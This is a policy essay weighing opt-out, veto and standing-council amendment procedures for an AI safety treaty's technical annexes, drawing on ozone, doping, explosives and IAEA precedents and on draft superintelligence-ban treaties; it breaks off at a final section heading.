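# Whether Opt-Out Amendment Procedures Suit Fast-Changing AI Safety Requirements

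## How opt-out amendment works and which AI rules it would update

An opt-out amendment procedure is a treaty rule under which an adopted change binds every party that does not object by a deadline. Lawyers also call it tacit acceptance, because silence counts as consent. Under explicit acceptance, the default in treaty law, a change binds only the parties that formally approve it, usually by ratification, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament. Treaties on shipping, chemicals and the ozone layer use opt-out rules to keep long technical lists current. The 1974 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea has such a rule, and by 2023 its parties had amended it 58 times.

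A treaty on AI safety would also need technical limits, some of which could become outdated within months. The states with most of the frontier developers and AI computing power, at present the United States and China, would have the most to gain from objecting when a limit tightens. Whether opt-out amendment suits such a treaty depends on how the procedure handles both problems, which varies with how it is drafted.

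### Main text and technical annexes

The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a handbook for treaty drafters, gives the usual layout of a treaty: a title and preamble, the main text, the final clauses, the signatures and, where needed, annexes. The main text sets out the parties' duties. The final clauses cover procedures such as entry into force, amendment and withdrawal. A technical annex holds the detailed lists, limits and methods, and often has its own, easier amendment rule. In an AI treaty, the main text might require each party to prevent the training of AI models above "the limit in Annex A", and Annex A would give the number.

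*Article 10*, the annex clause of the 1985 ozone convention published by the UN Environment Programme, makes annexes an integral part of the treaty, so a number moved into an annex keeps its full legal force. It also limits annexes to scientific, technical and administrative matters. If a change to an annex would require amending the convention itself, the annex change cannot take effect until that amendment is in force.

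For AI, the boundary between the annex and the main text would be hard to draw. Extending the treaty from training models to running them seems to belong in the main text, and lowering a training limit seems to belong in the annex. But a tenfold cut in that limit, though formally a change to one number, could outlaw a company's next product. A government may well see that as a political decision that its parliament should make.

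### One change under two procedures

A hypothetical treaty with 60 parties has an annex that bans training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure the computation that goes into training. This kind of limit is called a compute threshold. Researchers then find methods that reach the same capabilities with a tenth of the computation, so one party proposes lowering the threshold to 10²³ FLOP.

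The first steps are the same under either procedure. The proposing party circulates its text, and the conference of the parties debates it and votes. If the treaty requires a three-quarters majority, or 45 votes if everyone attends, and 50 parties vote in favour, the amendment is adopted. Adoption settles the wording but does not yet bind anyone. The depositary, the state or organisation that keeps the treaty and handles its paperwork, then notifies every party of the change. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 500 treaties, according to the United Nations handbook.

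Suppose that 26 governments care enough about the new threshold to approve it formally, four firmly oppose it, and the other 30 do nothing. Some of those 30 voted for the change at the conference, but their parliaments have full agendas or they have no ministry that deals with AI.

Under explicit acceptance, the treaty might require three-quarters of the parties, or 45, to formally approve the change before it takes effect. With only 26 approvals, the old threshold stays in place for everybody, including the 26 that approved the new one. If 19 more governments eventually approve the change, it enters into force only for the 45 that approved it.

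Under an opt-out rule on the ozone model, a party that cannot approve a change must tell the depositary in writing within six months of the depositary's notice. The depositary then informs the other parties of the objection. When the six months end, the new threshold binds the 56 parties that did not object. The four that objected keep the old threshold, and any of them can later replace its objection with an acceptance.

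Under the ozone clause, a change takes effect on the day the objection window closes. Other treaties add time for governments and industry to prepare, so the entry-into-force lag (the time from adoption or formal notice until a change becomes binding) can be longer than the objection window.

The two outcomes differ because opt-out counts the 30 silent parties as agreeing, while explicit acceptance counts them as refusing. Critics of opt-out worry that a state with few diplomats may miss a deadline and be bound by an obligation it never examined. Supporters reply that most silence on technical matters reflects a lack of time, and that a treaty will seldom change if amendments must wait for every parliament.

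### Individual opt-outs and blocking objections

The objections described so far are individual opt-outs, which free only the party that objects. Some treaties instead use blocking objections, where one objection, or a set number of them, stops the change for everyone. With blocking objections, the same four objectors can produce very different results.

If a single objection can block the change, the four defeat the new threshold and all 60 parties stay at 10²⁴. If blocking takes a third of the parties, the four fall 16 short and the change enters into force. It then binds the four as well, unless the treaty also allows individual opt-outs.

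An individual opt-out lets the willing parties go ahead but splits the treaty. If four of sixty parties object, 230 of the 1,770 pairs of parties, or 13 per cent, still deal with each other under the old threshold. That figure counts every state equally, which is misleading for AI. Four objectors with no AI industry would hardly matter, but if two objectors held most of the world's AI chips, the new threshold would restrain little.

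A blocking objection keeps one rule for all parties, but it lets objectors stop a change for everyone. The most detailed AI proposal of this kind is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours halting the development of AI far beyond human ability. A technical body would propose changes to the treaty's limits, and each member of an Executive Council could veto them. The council's first members would be the United States and China, and the other parties would have no comparable veto.

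### Four families of amendment procedure

A survey published in 2023 examined 691 environmental treaties signed between 1857 and 2015. Just under half (335) had their own amendment rules. Those treaties contained 491 separate amendment procedures, 163 of which applied only to annexes. The survey sorted the procedures into four groups by how much control each party keeps.

Under a hard veto, an amendment takes effect only if every party consents. For example, amending the Arctic states' agreement on marine oil pollution requires the written agreement of all parties, and the amendment enters into force 120 days after the last party reports that it has completed its internal procedures. A soft veto also requires consensus to adopt an amendment, but a party can then choose not to be bound by it. For example, parties to the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture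 adopt amendments by consensus, but two-thirds of them must then ratify an amendment, and it binds only those that do.

A soft majority procedure prevents any single state from vetoing the adoption of an amendment, but lets a reluctant minority stay out of it. Parties to the UN climate convention, for example, can adopt an amendment by a three-quarters vote if consensus fails. The amendment takes effect once three-quarters of the parties have accepted it, and it binds only those that accept it. Under a hard majority procedure, dissenting states must accept the amendment or, in most cases, leave the treaty. The International Tropical Timber Agreement uses a complicated version of this procedure, in which members' votes depend partly on their share of the timber trade. Once enough members have accepted an amendment, the rest have 90 days to ratify it or cease to be parties.

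All four of these examples rely on explicit acceptance, but opt-out procedures fit into the same four families. The invented AI treaty, with its majority vote and individual opt-outs, has a soft majority procedure. If the conference had to adopt changes by consensus, the procedure would be a soft veto. If one objection could block a change, it would be a hard veto, whatever the voting rule at the conference, because each party could still veto the change at the last step. If it took objections from a third of the parties to block a change, and individual objectors could not opt out, it would be a hard majority.

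Soft majority was the most common family, at 39 per cent of all procedures and 53 per cent of those written specifically for annexes. Treaties with such a procedure averaged 2.75 amendments, against 0.87 for hard veto treaties and 0.62 for soft veto ones. Part of this gap probably reflects what the treaties regulate, since soft majority treaties more often had annexes full of quotas and standards that need regular revision. They were also much larger, with a median of 38 parties against 8 for hard veto treaties. Both differences weaken the evidence for majority rules.

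Hard majority procedures were rare, at 6 per cent. Only 16 of the 491 procedures could bind a party that objected and stayed in the treaty, and most of those covered minor matters or states with little at stake.

### Which AI rules would need updating

The draft by Scher and colleagues is far stricter than most governments would now consider, and they describe their numbers as best guesses. It is still a useful inventory, because a milder treaty would need many of the same kinds of rule. They put the numbers in the main text to make the proposal concrete, and expect that a real agreement would leave such details out of the main text. The table lists the main candidates for an annex, fastest-ageing first. The paces are estimates based on what drives change in each rule, not measurements.

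| Rule in the annex | Version in Scher and colleagues' draft | What makes it age | Likely pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods | Checks on models during and after monitored training | New models outgrow the tests | Months |
| Lists of restricted research and permitted techniques | Limits on research into better AI methods; a whitelist for larger training runs | Researchers invent methods the lists do not mention | Months |
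| Compute thresholds | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval needed above 10²² | Better algorithms and data | Months to a year or two |
| Size of chip clusters that need monitoring | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Cheaper chips; training spread over many small sites | A few years |
| Inspection methods | Site visits, chip registers, notice of transfers | New monitoring hardware; new ways of hiding chips | Several years |

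Evaluation methods come first because a test loses its value once every new model passes it, or once developers have trained their models on similar questions. They are also the rules regulators would most like to rely on. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by their abilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training. They propose limiting computation instead because inspectors can measure it.

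As algorithms improve, a fixed compute threshold permits increasingly capable models, so the rule becomes looser unless someone amends it. If, for example, the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, then after three years a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow what had once taken 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than Scher and colleagues report for DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) or gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴), two models that were near the frontier when they wrote. They set their ban below the level of such models partly to leave room for algorithmic progress. They also set a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models.

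The effect of a delay in updating a research list depends on whether the list bans methods or approves them. If it bans them, a new and dangerous method stays legal until somebody adds it. Under the draft, training runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on a whitelist, so a slow update holds up developers but leaves the safety limit intact. A treaty with a slow amendment procedure could therefore reduce the safety risk from delay to some extent by preferring whitelists, though its industries would have to wait longer to use new techniques.

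The rule on chip clusters should last longer because it measures them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, so a faster chip counts as several. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which few private individuals would spend. Falling prices will gradually let more people buy such clusters.

However, the cluster limit depends on the compute threshold. Sixteen H100s running at full speed perform 10²² operations in about a week, so a group trying to break the ban using unmonitored chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. If the parties cut the threshold to 10²³, as in the invented case, the wait would shrink to about ten weeks, and the annex would probably need a smaller cluster limit too. Under individual opt-outs, a party could accept one of these changes and object to the other.

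Inspection methods look the most durable. They are the core of verification, the monitoring and reporting that parties use to check one another's compliance. The draft requires a register of chip clusters updated at least every 90 days, 14 days' notice before chips move, and physical access for inspectors. Arms control treaties have used similar tools for decades. Tamper-resistant monitoring hardware, which Scher and colleagues hope will eventually replace some inspector visits, is the most likely cause of a large revision.

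Some changes would be too large to handle by amending an annex. If a new kind of AI emerged that did not need large numbers of specialised chips, the compute thresholds and chip rules would lose much of their purpose, and the parties would have to renegotiate the main text.

### Where treaty diplomacy on AI stands in December 2026

No treaty in force contains technical limits of this kind. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is meant to be legally binding, but it sets no compute thresholds or chip limits. It aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, according to the Council of Europe (2026). It had 21 signatories by 15 June 2026. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains that the convention enters into force about three months after it receives five ratifications,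 including three from Council of Europe members. The European Union ratified it in May 2026. As of June, Canada, Japan and Israel had signed but not ratified it, according to the Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

Governments at the United Nations are still discussing whether to start work on a framework for AI risks. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI warned in June 2026 that the technology was outpacing governments' ability to adapt, and that states met in Geneva in July for a first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop within a year a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" with independent oversight,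 according to the AFP report in The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The UN's own news service, in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), quoted a more modest request, that states "begin discussions". The framework it described would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models.

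Several of those items would need the kind of detail that treaties put in annexes, but Guterres did not specify a treaty. The next day, at the Security Council, he again urged negotiations on a legally binding instrument for lethal autonomous weapons, while for frontier AI he asked for common baselines and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the Barbados summit ended with a call for governments and companies to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries.

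The leading AI states have shown little interest in doing more. AFP described international regulation as nearly unattainable while the United States and China compete for the lead in AI, and reported that American technology executives had agreed in September to a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety.

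## The case for opt-out amendment

Supporters of opt-out amendment argue that workload delays treaty updates more often than disagreement does. Suppose nobody opposes the lower compute threshold in the invented 60-party treaty, and each government has a 30 per cent chance of completing its approval in any year. The 45 required approvals would take almost four years. Under the ozone rule, the same change would bind all 60 parties six months after the depositary's notice.

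### Preserved consent and the cost of objecting

A party that disagrees can keep its old obligations by sending one letter before the deadline. Supporters see this exit as a concession needed for majority voting, because governments dislike letting other states rewrite their duties and the exit makes that risk tolerable. In exchange, each government gives up the power to block an amendment for the other parties.

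Consensus rules let a single party block a decision. On 21 November 2026 in Geneva, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who decide by consensus, failed to open treaty negotiations on AI weapons. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Opt-out clauses update existing rules, so one would not have helped in Geneva. But if an AI treaty required consensus to change its annexes, any party could block each new threshold in the same way.

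Requiring explicit acceptance of amendments can leave states under different versions of a treaty, just as individual opt-outs do, and often by accident. A map in Trade β Blog's *Is it time for WTO members to rethink how ratifications work?* (2023) shows Côte d'Ivoire under the amended version of the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property and neighbouring Ghana under the original. The blog attributes the difference to ratification alone.

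In the hypothetical treaty, explicit acceptance would divide the parties more than an opt-out procedure would. If 45 of the 60 parties eventually approve the new threshold, the other 15 stay under the old one, although only four of them oppose the change. The old threshold then governs 780 of the 1,770 pairs of parties, or 44 per cent. Under an opt-out procedure, only the four objectors would stay out, and the old threshold would govern 13 per cent of the pairs.

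Supporters also expect that having to object publicly will discourage some objections. Under explicit acceptance, a government can vote for a change at the conference, take credit for it and never ratify it. Scholars call this an empty promise, and it is easy to make because the government does not have to explain why it has not ratified. Under an opt-out rule, the same government has to refuse in writing, and the depositary notifies every other party.

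It is uncertain how much this cost deters states from objecting. The 2023 survey of environmental treaties assumed such a cost when classifying amendment procedures but did not measure it. The cost probably varies widely. A small state that depends on its neighbours' goodwill may hesitate to object alone, while a government whose own industry is demanding an objection may gain from objecting.

### What the amendment counts show

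The same survey found that environmental treaties with their own amendment rules averaged 1.42 amendments each, compared with 0.10 for those without. A treaty without such rules is amended under general treaty law, which normally requires every party to agree to a change, so supporters can read the gap as the benefit of planning for revision.

The comparison does not prove that the rules caused the amendments. Treaties with amendment rules were larger, with a median of 13 parties against 6. Large treaties are more likely to have regular conferences and permanent staff, who produce proposals for change, whereas a handful of states can negotiate a new agreement instead. The expectation of amendments may also have led to the rules, since negotiators who expect to revise a treaty have more reason to write a procedure for it. The figures also cover every kind of amendment rule. More than half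 of the procedures in the survey let any single party veto the adoption of a change, so the average is weak evidence about opt-out rules.

Among treaties that had been amended at least once, those with amendment rules averaged 5.58 amendments and those without averaged 2.33. Combined with the overall averages, these figures imply that parties had amended only about a quarter of the treaties with amendment rules and about 4 per cent of those without.

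The 1974 ship safety convention is better evidence, because it has an opt-out rule and its parties use that rule regularly. By 2023 they had amended the convention 58 times, more than once a year, and had changed its codes and other mandatory instruments 115 times. This shows that a treaty can undergo frequent technical revision under such a rule for half a century. The count does not show how many of the 58 amendments would have taken effect if ratification had been required.

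### Two treaties with opponents who adapt

AI differs from ship safety in an important way because developers can look for gaps in the rules, while hazards such as storms and engine fires do not change in response to them. A developer facing a compute threshold might well search for training methods that inspectors do not count. Two treaties, one on doping and one on explosives, deal with opponents who behave more like that developer.

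UNESCO's *International Convention Against Doping in Sport* (2005) commits governments to restrict the substances and methods on a Prohibited List, which forms Annex I of the treaty. Like a ban on research methods, the list falls behind whenever somebody invents something new. The World Anti-Doping Agency, a foundation under Swiss law, therefore revises it every year after consulting widely. The new list binds the governments that do not object in time.

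The convention makes its annexes legally binding but includes some related documents, such as the sports world's own anti-doping code, for information only. Governments thus chose which parts of a fast-changing body of rules they would accept by not objecting.

The timing is quick by treaty standards. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Narcotics (UNESCO)*, an entry in the country's treaty series, parties received notice of one set of annex changes on 1 October 2022, and the changes took effect 92 days later, on 1 January 2023. Global Affairs Canada reports that an earlier set, adopted in Paris on 24 September 2017, took effect 99 days after adoption, on 1 January 2018.

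Not every party keeps to this timetable. The 2023 changes did not bind Canada until 20 June, almost six months after they took effect elsewhere. An earlier notice, dated 1 October 2021, led to changes that entered into force for Canada on 6 May 2022, according to Global Affairs Canada. In 2023, at least, the other parties did not have to wait for Canada, and supporters say the procedure should work this way.

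The doping treaty's annex copies a list that sport already treats as mandatory, so new bans reach athletes even if governments act slowly. A separate treaty from 1989, the Council of Europe's *Anti-Doping Convention* (2023), uses the same list, and its monitoring group approved the 2024 version on 10 November 2023, 52 days before it took effect. An AI treaty would lack the advantage of an existing mandatory list, because no worldwide body yet writes limits that AI developers must follow. Its annex would have to impose those limits itself, so governments would probably examine it more closely.

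The explosives treaty began with the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988, which killed 270 people. The bombers had hidden the plastic explosive Semtex inside a radio cassette player. Semtex had so little odour that the equipment of the time could hardly detect it. Under the 1991 convention, states must ensure that manufacturers mix a detectable chemical into plastic explosives. A technical annex lists the approved chemicals and their minimum concentrations.

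In *Preliminary Report of the Rapporteur of the Legal Committee*, Piera Valdés explains how the annex changes. The committee belongs to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that administers the treaty. A commission of 15 to 19 explosives experts follows technical developments and proposes amendments. ICAO's governing body, the Council, decides whether to send a proposal to the parties, which then have 90 days to comment. The commission considers the comments, and the Council must invite any party that raised a concern to consult the experts directly. If the Council still supports the proposal, it circulates the text for adoption, which starts a second 90-day period.

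Silence counts as agreement in this second period. If fewer than five parties object in writing, the amendment takes effect 180 days later, unless it sets a different period. It binds only the parties that did not object, but an objector can accept it at any later time. If five or more object, the Council returns the proposal to the commission and may also call a conference of all the parties.

The procedure lets individual parties opt out of a change, and it lets about 3 per cent of the 156 parties block the change by objecting. A few countries that produce explosives could therefore act together to protect their industries. The fixed periods add up to 360 days, not counting the commission's review.

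The parties have used this procedure only twice. The first amendment, in force since March 2002, removed one chemical from the approved list. The second, in force since December 2005, revised the minimum concentration of another. By 2020 several governments were asking whether the commission still had a purpose, and ICAO's Council has since concluded that it has achieved its objectives.

The annex has changed only twice in more than two decades, perhaps because it was well written or perhaps because it covers too little. During the negotiations, some states wanted the treaty to cover other types of explosive. The United States, the Soviet Union, China, France and others refused, partly because a narrow treaty would be ratified faster, and suggested dealing with later discoveries in a protocol. The treaty therefore does not cover other types of explosive that a bomber might switch to, and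 amending the annex cannot extend it to them.

The main text has no amendment clause, which Piera Valdés expects to make any revision slower and more expensive. Among other ICAO treaties, a 2014 protocol on offences aboard aircraft took more than five years to negotiate, and two 2010 agreements on attacks against aviation took nine. Supporters of opt-out amendment can fairly cite those negotiation times as the alternative. But the doping and explosives treaties have similar procedures and very different records, so an opt-out rule alone does not keep an annex current. The doping list stays current because a specialist agency revises it every year and the treaty's scope is wide enough to take in new drugs.

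### Who has proposed it for AI

Few people have proposed opt-out amendment for AI by name. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas observe that proposals for AI treaties often neglect treaty design. They share the supporters' main worry that a single detailed treaty could lock in AI rules for decades, because multilateral treaties are hard to amend.

They recommend a different remedy, a framework convention. States would first accept broad duties, along with detailed rules where they already agree, and then add further detail in separate protocols. Protocols can be slow too. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force eleven years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after it, although the Montreal Protocol entered into force only four months after the ozone convention. The two approaches are compatible, since a protocol can have annexes with their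 own opt-out rule.

The closest thing to a named proposal is in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft would ban the creation of artificial superintelligence. Under its revision clause, Article XIV, a third of the parties must first support considering an amendment. If the treaty's Executive Council then recommends it, the amendment is "considered approved if no State Party rejects it within 90 days".

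This clause treats silence as consent, but a single rejection defeats the amendment for everyone, and no party can opt out individually. That makes sense for a ban on superintelligence, because a party that stayed out could build what the others had forbidden. The draft's secretariat can change technical definitions and implementation methods with a majority vote of the Executive Council, so those changes don't rely on silence.

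Scher and colleagues are more tentative. They mention that their draft could add an easier way to approve technical changes, modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The case for opt-out amendment rests on combining silence as consent with a free exit for objectors, and none of these proposals combines the two.

### Whether the precedents are too small

Critics can answer that governments accept silence as consent only where little is at stake. Replacing one marking chemical with another costs an explosives manufacturer little, and a longer list of banned drugs does not weaken any state. The stakes of lowering a compute threshold are far higher. A government with a leading AI company would watch the deadline closely, so it would not become bound by the change through inattention.

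Supporters can reply that the annex changes were small because the main text of the 1991 convention had already settled the large questions. Some of the hardest arguments at the conference concerned military exemptions, existing stockpiles and the treaty's scope, and the main text dealt with all three. For example, it gave armed forces fifteen years to use up or destroy their unmarked plastic explosives. The annex covered the remaining questions, which governments were willing to leave to chemists.

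An AI treaty could divide its rules in a similar way. Its main text could describe the level of capability the parties refuse to allow, and amendments to its annex could adjust the tests and thresholds that keep models below that level. Better algorithms loosen a fixed threshold every year, so lowering it would often just restore the limit that parliaments originally ratified.

This reply works well for evaluation methods. It works for compute thresholds only if the parties can agree on how much algorithms have improved, and a state with a large AI industry will have its own estimate. If that state rejects the official estimate, it can object to the amendment and keep the old threshold.

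## The case for a standing body that changes the rules for everyone

Individual opt-outs make sense only if a treaty can tolerate some parties staying under an older rule. Scher and colleagues think an AI treaty cannot, because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. They propose that a small council, working with a technical body, change the limits for all parties at once. A party that disliked a change could argue against it or leave the treaty, but could not stay in and keep the old limits.

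Their own drafting shows how quickly such numbers change. In the August talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) put the largest chip cluster that could go unmonitored at about eight H100-equivalents. The November draft sets the limit at sixteen, though according to its notes the technical body might have to lower it back to eight.

### How the draft agreement changes a limit

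Under Article III of the November draft, a Coalition Technical Body proposes changes. Either member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can veto them. The Council also appoints the Director-General, who heads the technical body, for a four-year term that can be renewed once.

Evidence for a change would come mainly from the technical body's tests, which Article XIII allows on any model trained within the limits. If the tests confirmed the tenfold gain in the invented case, the technical body would propose the lower threshold, which would apply to every party unless the United States or China vetoed it. The other parties would have no vote and no period in which to object. The draft sets no deadline for the veto. A real treaty would need one so that parties could tell when a change had become final.

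Most of the other technical rules follow the same pattern. Under Article IV, the technical body keeps the whitelist of permitted training techniques and can exempt safe uses such as medical technology, even above the ban threshold. Under Article VII, it chooses the methods for monitoring chips. If those methods stop giving enough assurance, owners must switch off their chips until better methods exist, so late updates to this rule harm industry more than safety. Under Article VIII, a research division sorts restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work they must prohibit. Every party has a representative in that division, which is the only routine way for states outside the Council to take part in changing the rules.

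Article XIV lets the Council amend the main text as well as the technical limits, and an amendment takes effect as soon as the Council's members agree. Other parties may send recommendations, which the Council need not adopt, and may attend a review conference every three years.

### The thirty-day emergency power

If inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change three things without waiting for the Council: the compute thresholds, the size of cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, so either member can end it by refusing approval.

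The power would matter more for sudden discoveries than for steady progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen threefold a year. At that rate, a fixed threshold loosens by only about 9 per cent in thirty days, which is too little to call for emergency action. But they also cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold. After another discovery of that size, developers could start training much more capable models within the old limit before the Council had met.

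If the Council does nothing, an ordinary change seems to stand, but an emergency change ends after thirty days. That is a sensible check on a power the Director-General holds alone. Still, thirty days is not long to persuade two rival governments that a discovery is dangerous, and a developer who expected them to disagree could wait for the change to lapse. The draft does not settle whether the Director-General could then issue the same change again, or whether a Council member could use its general veto before the thirty days were up.

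### A majority vote in the website version

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the book's website, has the same emergency power but a very different Council.

| | November 2025 draft | Book website draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | United States and China at first | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members |
| Ordinary technical change | Either member can veto it | Majority of members voting, if 24 hours bring no consensus |
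| Emergency change after 30 days | Lapses unless all members approve | Lapses unless a majority approves |
| Choice of Director-General | All members must agree | Two-thirds majority |
| Amendment of the main text | All Council members must agree | All parties must accept; silence for 90 days counts as acceptance if the Council recommends the change |

Ten of the fifteen members make a quorum in the website version. If only ten attended, six votes could lower the compute threshold for every party, even if the United States and China both voted against it. No single government could block changes to the rules, but the two states with the most AI computing power would have to accept that others might outvote them.

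The website notes concede that this much centralisation requires a lot of trust. Governments might refuse to give an international agency such authority, or suspect that its most powerful member would control it. The notes mention an alternative in which the United States and China begin with their own treaty and bring in other countries later. The November draft moves towards this by putting the two states in charge, though it still seeks worldwide membership from the start.

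Scher and colleagues argue that requiring fewer states to agree makes the treaty more responsive. That is true when the two governments see a problem the same way, but when they don't, a vote among fifteen members would be faster because it could go ahead without their agreement.

### The record of the nuclear inspection lists

The closest precedent for a council that amends technical lists for everyone is at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes to check that they are not supplying weapons programmes. In 1997 its Board of Governors approved the Model Additional Protocol, a template for agreements under which states give inspectors more information. One annex lists 15 activities, such as making centrifuge parts, and a state must declare the scale of each one every year. The other annex lists equipment whose exports the state must report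 every quarter.

Under Article 16 of the IAEA Additional Protocol, the Board can amend either of the protocol's annexed lists on the advice of a working group of experts, and the change takes effect four months later (Goodman and Stern 2023, *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol*). Mayhew (2023) explains that the annexes of all Additional Protocols then update automatically, so no state can opt out. According to Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues (2023), in *Panel Discussion*, the purpose was to keep states from having different reporting duties. About three-quarters of the roughly 180 states with full inspection agreements had an Additional Protocol by then, so a single Board decision would have reached about 135 countries.

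During the negotiations in 1996, some states wanted to require explicit acceptance, with each party approving changes to the lists, but others thought this too cumbersome. Belgium proposed a compromise, a working group that any IAEA member could join. This let states outside the Board contribute to the advice but not vote on the decision. The easy amendment rule also helped negotiators reach the original agreement. When states could not agree whether to list tritium, a hydrogen isotope used in some nuclear weapons, the chair suggested adopting the items that everyone accepted and adding others later.

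Goodman and Stern report that by 2023, 26 years after the Board approved the protocol, no state had formally proposed an amendment. Meanwhile, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the exporting countries whose control list was the basis for the equipment annex, kept revising that list. Sevini and colleagues count ten additions since 1997. For example, the suppliers added special valves for uranium enrichment plants in 2007, but the annex still lacked them in 2023.

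In 2006 the agency's staff suggested a review to an advisory committee on strengthening inspections. *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew, 2022) reports that the committee met six times without agreeing on a recommendation on any subject, and that most observers saw its work as political rather than technical. Sevini and colleagues give two other reasons for the standstill. Some governments may fear having to change their national laws, and the member states and the staff would each prefer the other to make the first move. The working group would also probably decide by consensus, which would slow a procedure that looks quick on paper.

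This record should seriously worry supporters of a standing body, because the IAEA lists only determine what states must report. An AI council would decide what states may build, so its members would have far more to lose from a change. On the other hand, governments could neglect the reporting lists without much harm because an outdated list rarely causes a crisis, but neglecting an outdated AI limit may not be as safe.

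The draft AI agreement addresses the reluctance to go first. It gives a specialist body the job of proposing changes, as with the doping list, and that body's tests of new models would give it regular reasons to do so. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments, which bind every party to tighter limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, are a more encouraging precedent for rules without opt-outs, but all the parties to the Protocol take part in deciding on them.

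### Treaties between two nuclear powers

The mutual veto in the November draft resembles the way Washington and Moscow ran their nuclear arms treaties. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* cites the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the strategic arms treaties that ended with New START. All of them left implementation and verification to the two parties and, as Scher points out, created no third body to do the work. This arrangement could support intrusive checks between rivals. Under the 1991 strategic arms treaty, inspectors made hundreds of site visits in the first few years.

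A mutual veto is normal in a treaty between two states, because neither can acquire a new duty without agreeing to it. But the American and Soviet negotiators were limiting their own countries' missiles. The Council in the AI draft would set limits for dozens of other countries under the same veto, and the bilateral treaties offer no precedent for that.

They also show that a party can leave a treaty when it cannot get its way inside it. The United States left the intermediate-range missile treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it, although the treaty had no end date. A Council member that wanted looser AI limits might likewise threaten to withdraw.

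### Parties outside the Council

If the hypothetical 60-party treaty had this Council, the United States and China would set the limits for the other 58 parties. Any training run above 10²² FLOP, in any country, would also need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

A party that objected could withdraw on twelve months' notice, but it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. If other states later found credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence, the draft would allow them to respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. Under an opt-out rule, a government that disagrees with an amendment only has to send a letter to the depositary.

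Scher and colleagues reply that the Council reflects where power over AI already lies, because no agreement can work without the United States and China, and both will insist on controlling any limits that bind them. The Council could grow to include other states with significant power or leverage over AI development, and Scher and colleagues deliberately leave its eventual membership to negotiation. Council members would pay the organisation's regular budget. Other governments would get security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining, while states outside the treaty would find it hard to buy AI chips. Scher and colleagues also mention economic sanctions for states that are still reluctant to join.

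These replies explain why many governments might join, but some would join under pressure. A better defence is that each state accepts the amendment procedure when it ratifies the treaty, as states with an Additional Protocol did. But those states only agreed to let the Board change two lists, whereas a party to the AI draft would be letting two other governments rewrite its main duties. Limiting the Council to technical annexes and requiring wider approval for changes to the main text would answer much of this objection without slowing the updates that need to be fast.

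### What a veto would freeze

Scher and colleagues present the consensus requirement as a protection, because neither government could relax the limits under short-term pressure without the other's agreement. This guards against deliberate relaxation, but a government that wanted a looser rule could veto each update while better algorithms made the existing threshold less effective.

The approval rule for individual training runs partly protects against a veto. If China vetoed a cut from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, American inspectors could refuse to approve any run above 10²³, and Chinese inspectors could do the same if the United States cast the veto. This would probably lead to retaliation and a halt to all large training runs, which would be costly but would not let capabilities grow.

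A freeze would do more damage at the lower threshold, because runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. If the threefold yearly improvement continued, an unapproved run of about that size could, after a little over four years, match what a run at the ban level of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve at the start. The draft's limits on research are meant to slow this improvement, but how well they would work is uncertain, and Scher describes checking compliance with them as one of the plan's weak points.

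A deadlock could also disable the emergency power. Appointing a Director-General requires both Council members to agree, so either one could leave the post empty when a term ended. The draft names nobody else who could issue an emergency change.

The notes to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* suggest reducing the damage by using different procedures for different rules, depending on how much each rule matters and how quickly technology might overtake it. The technical body could then update evaluation and inspection methods on its own authority, and a dispute over one threshold would not hold up changes to other rules. The Council would still have to agree on the thresholds, where the commercial and military stakes are highest.

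## The case for treaty wording that rarely needs amending

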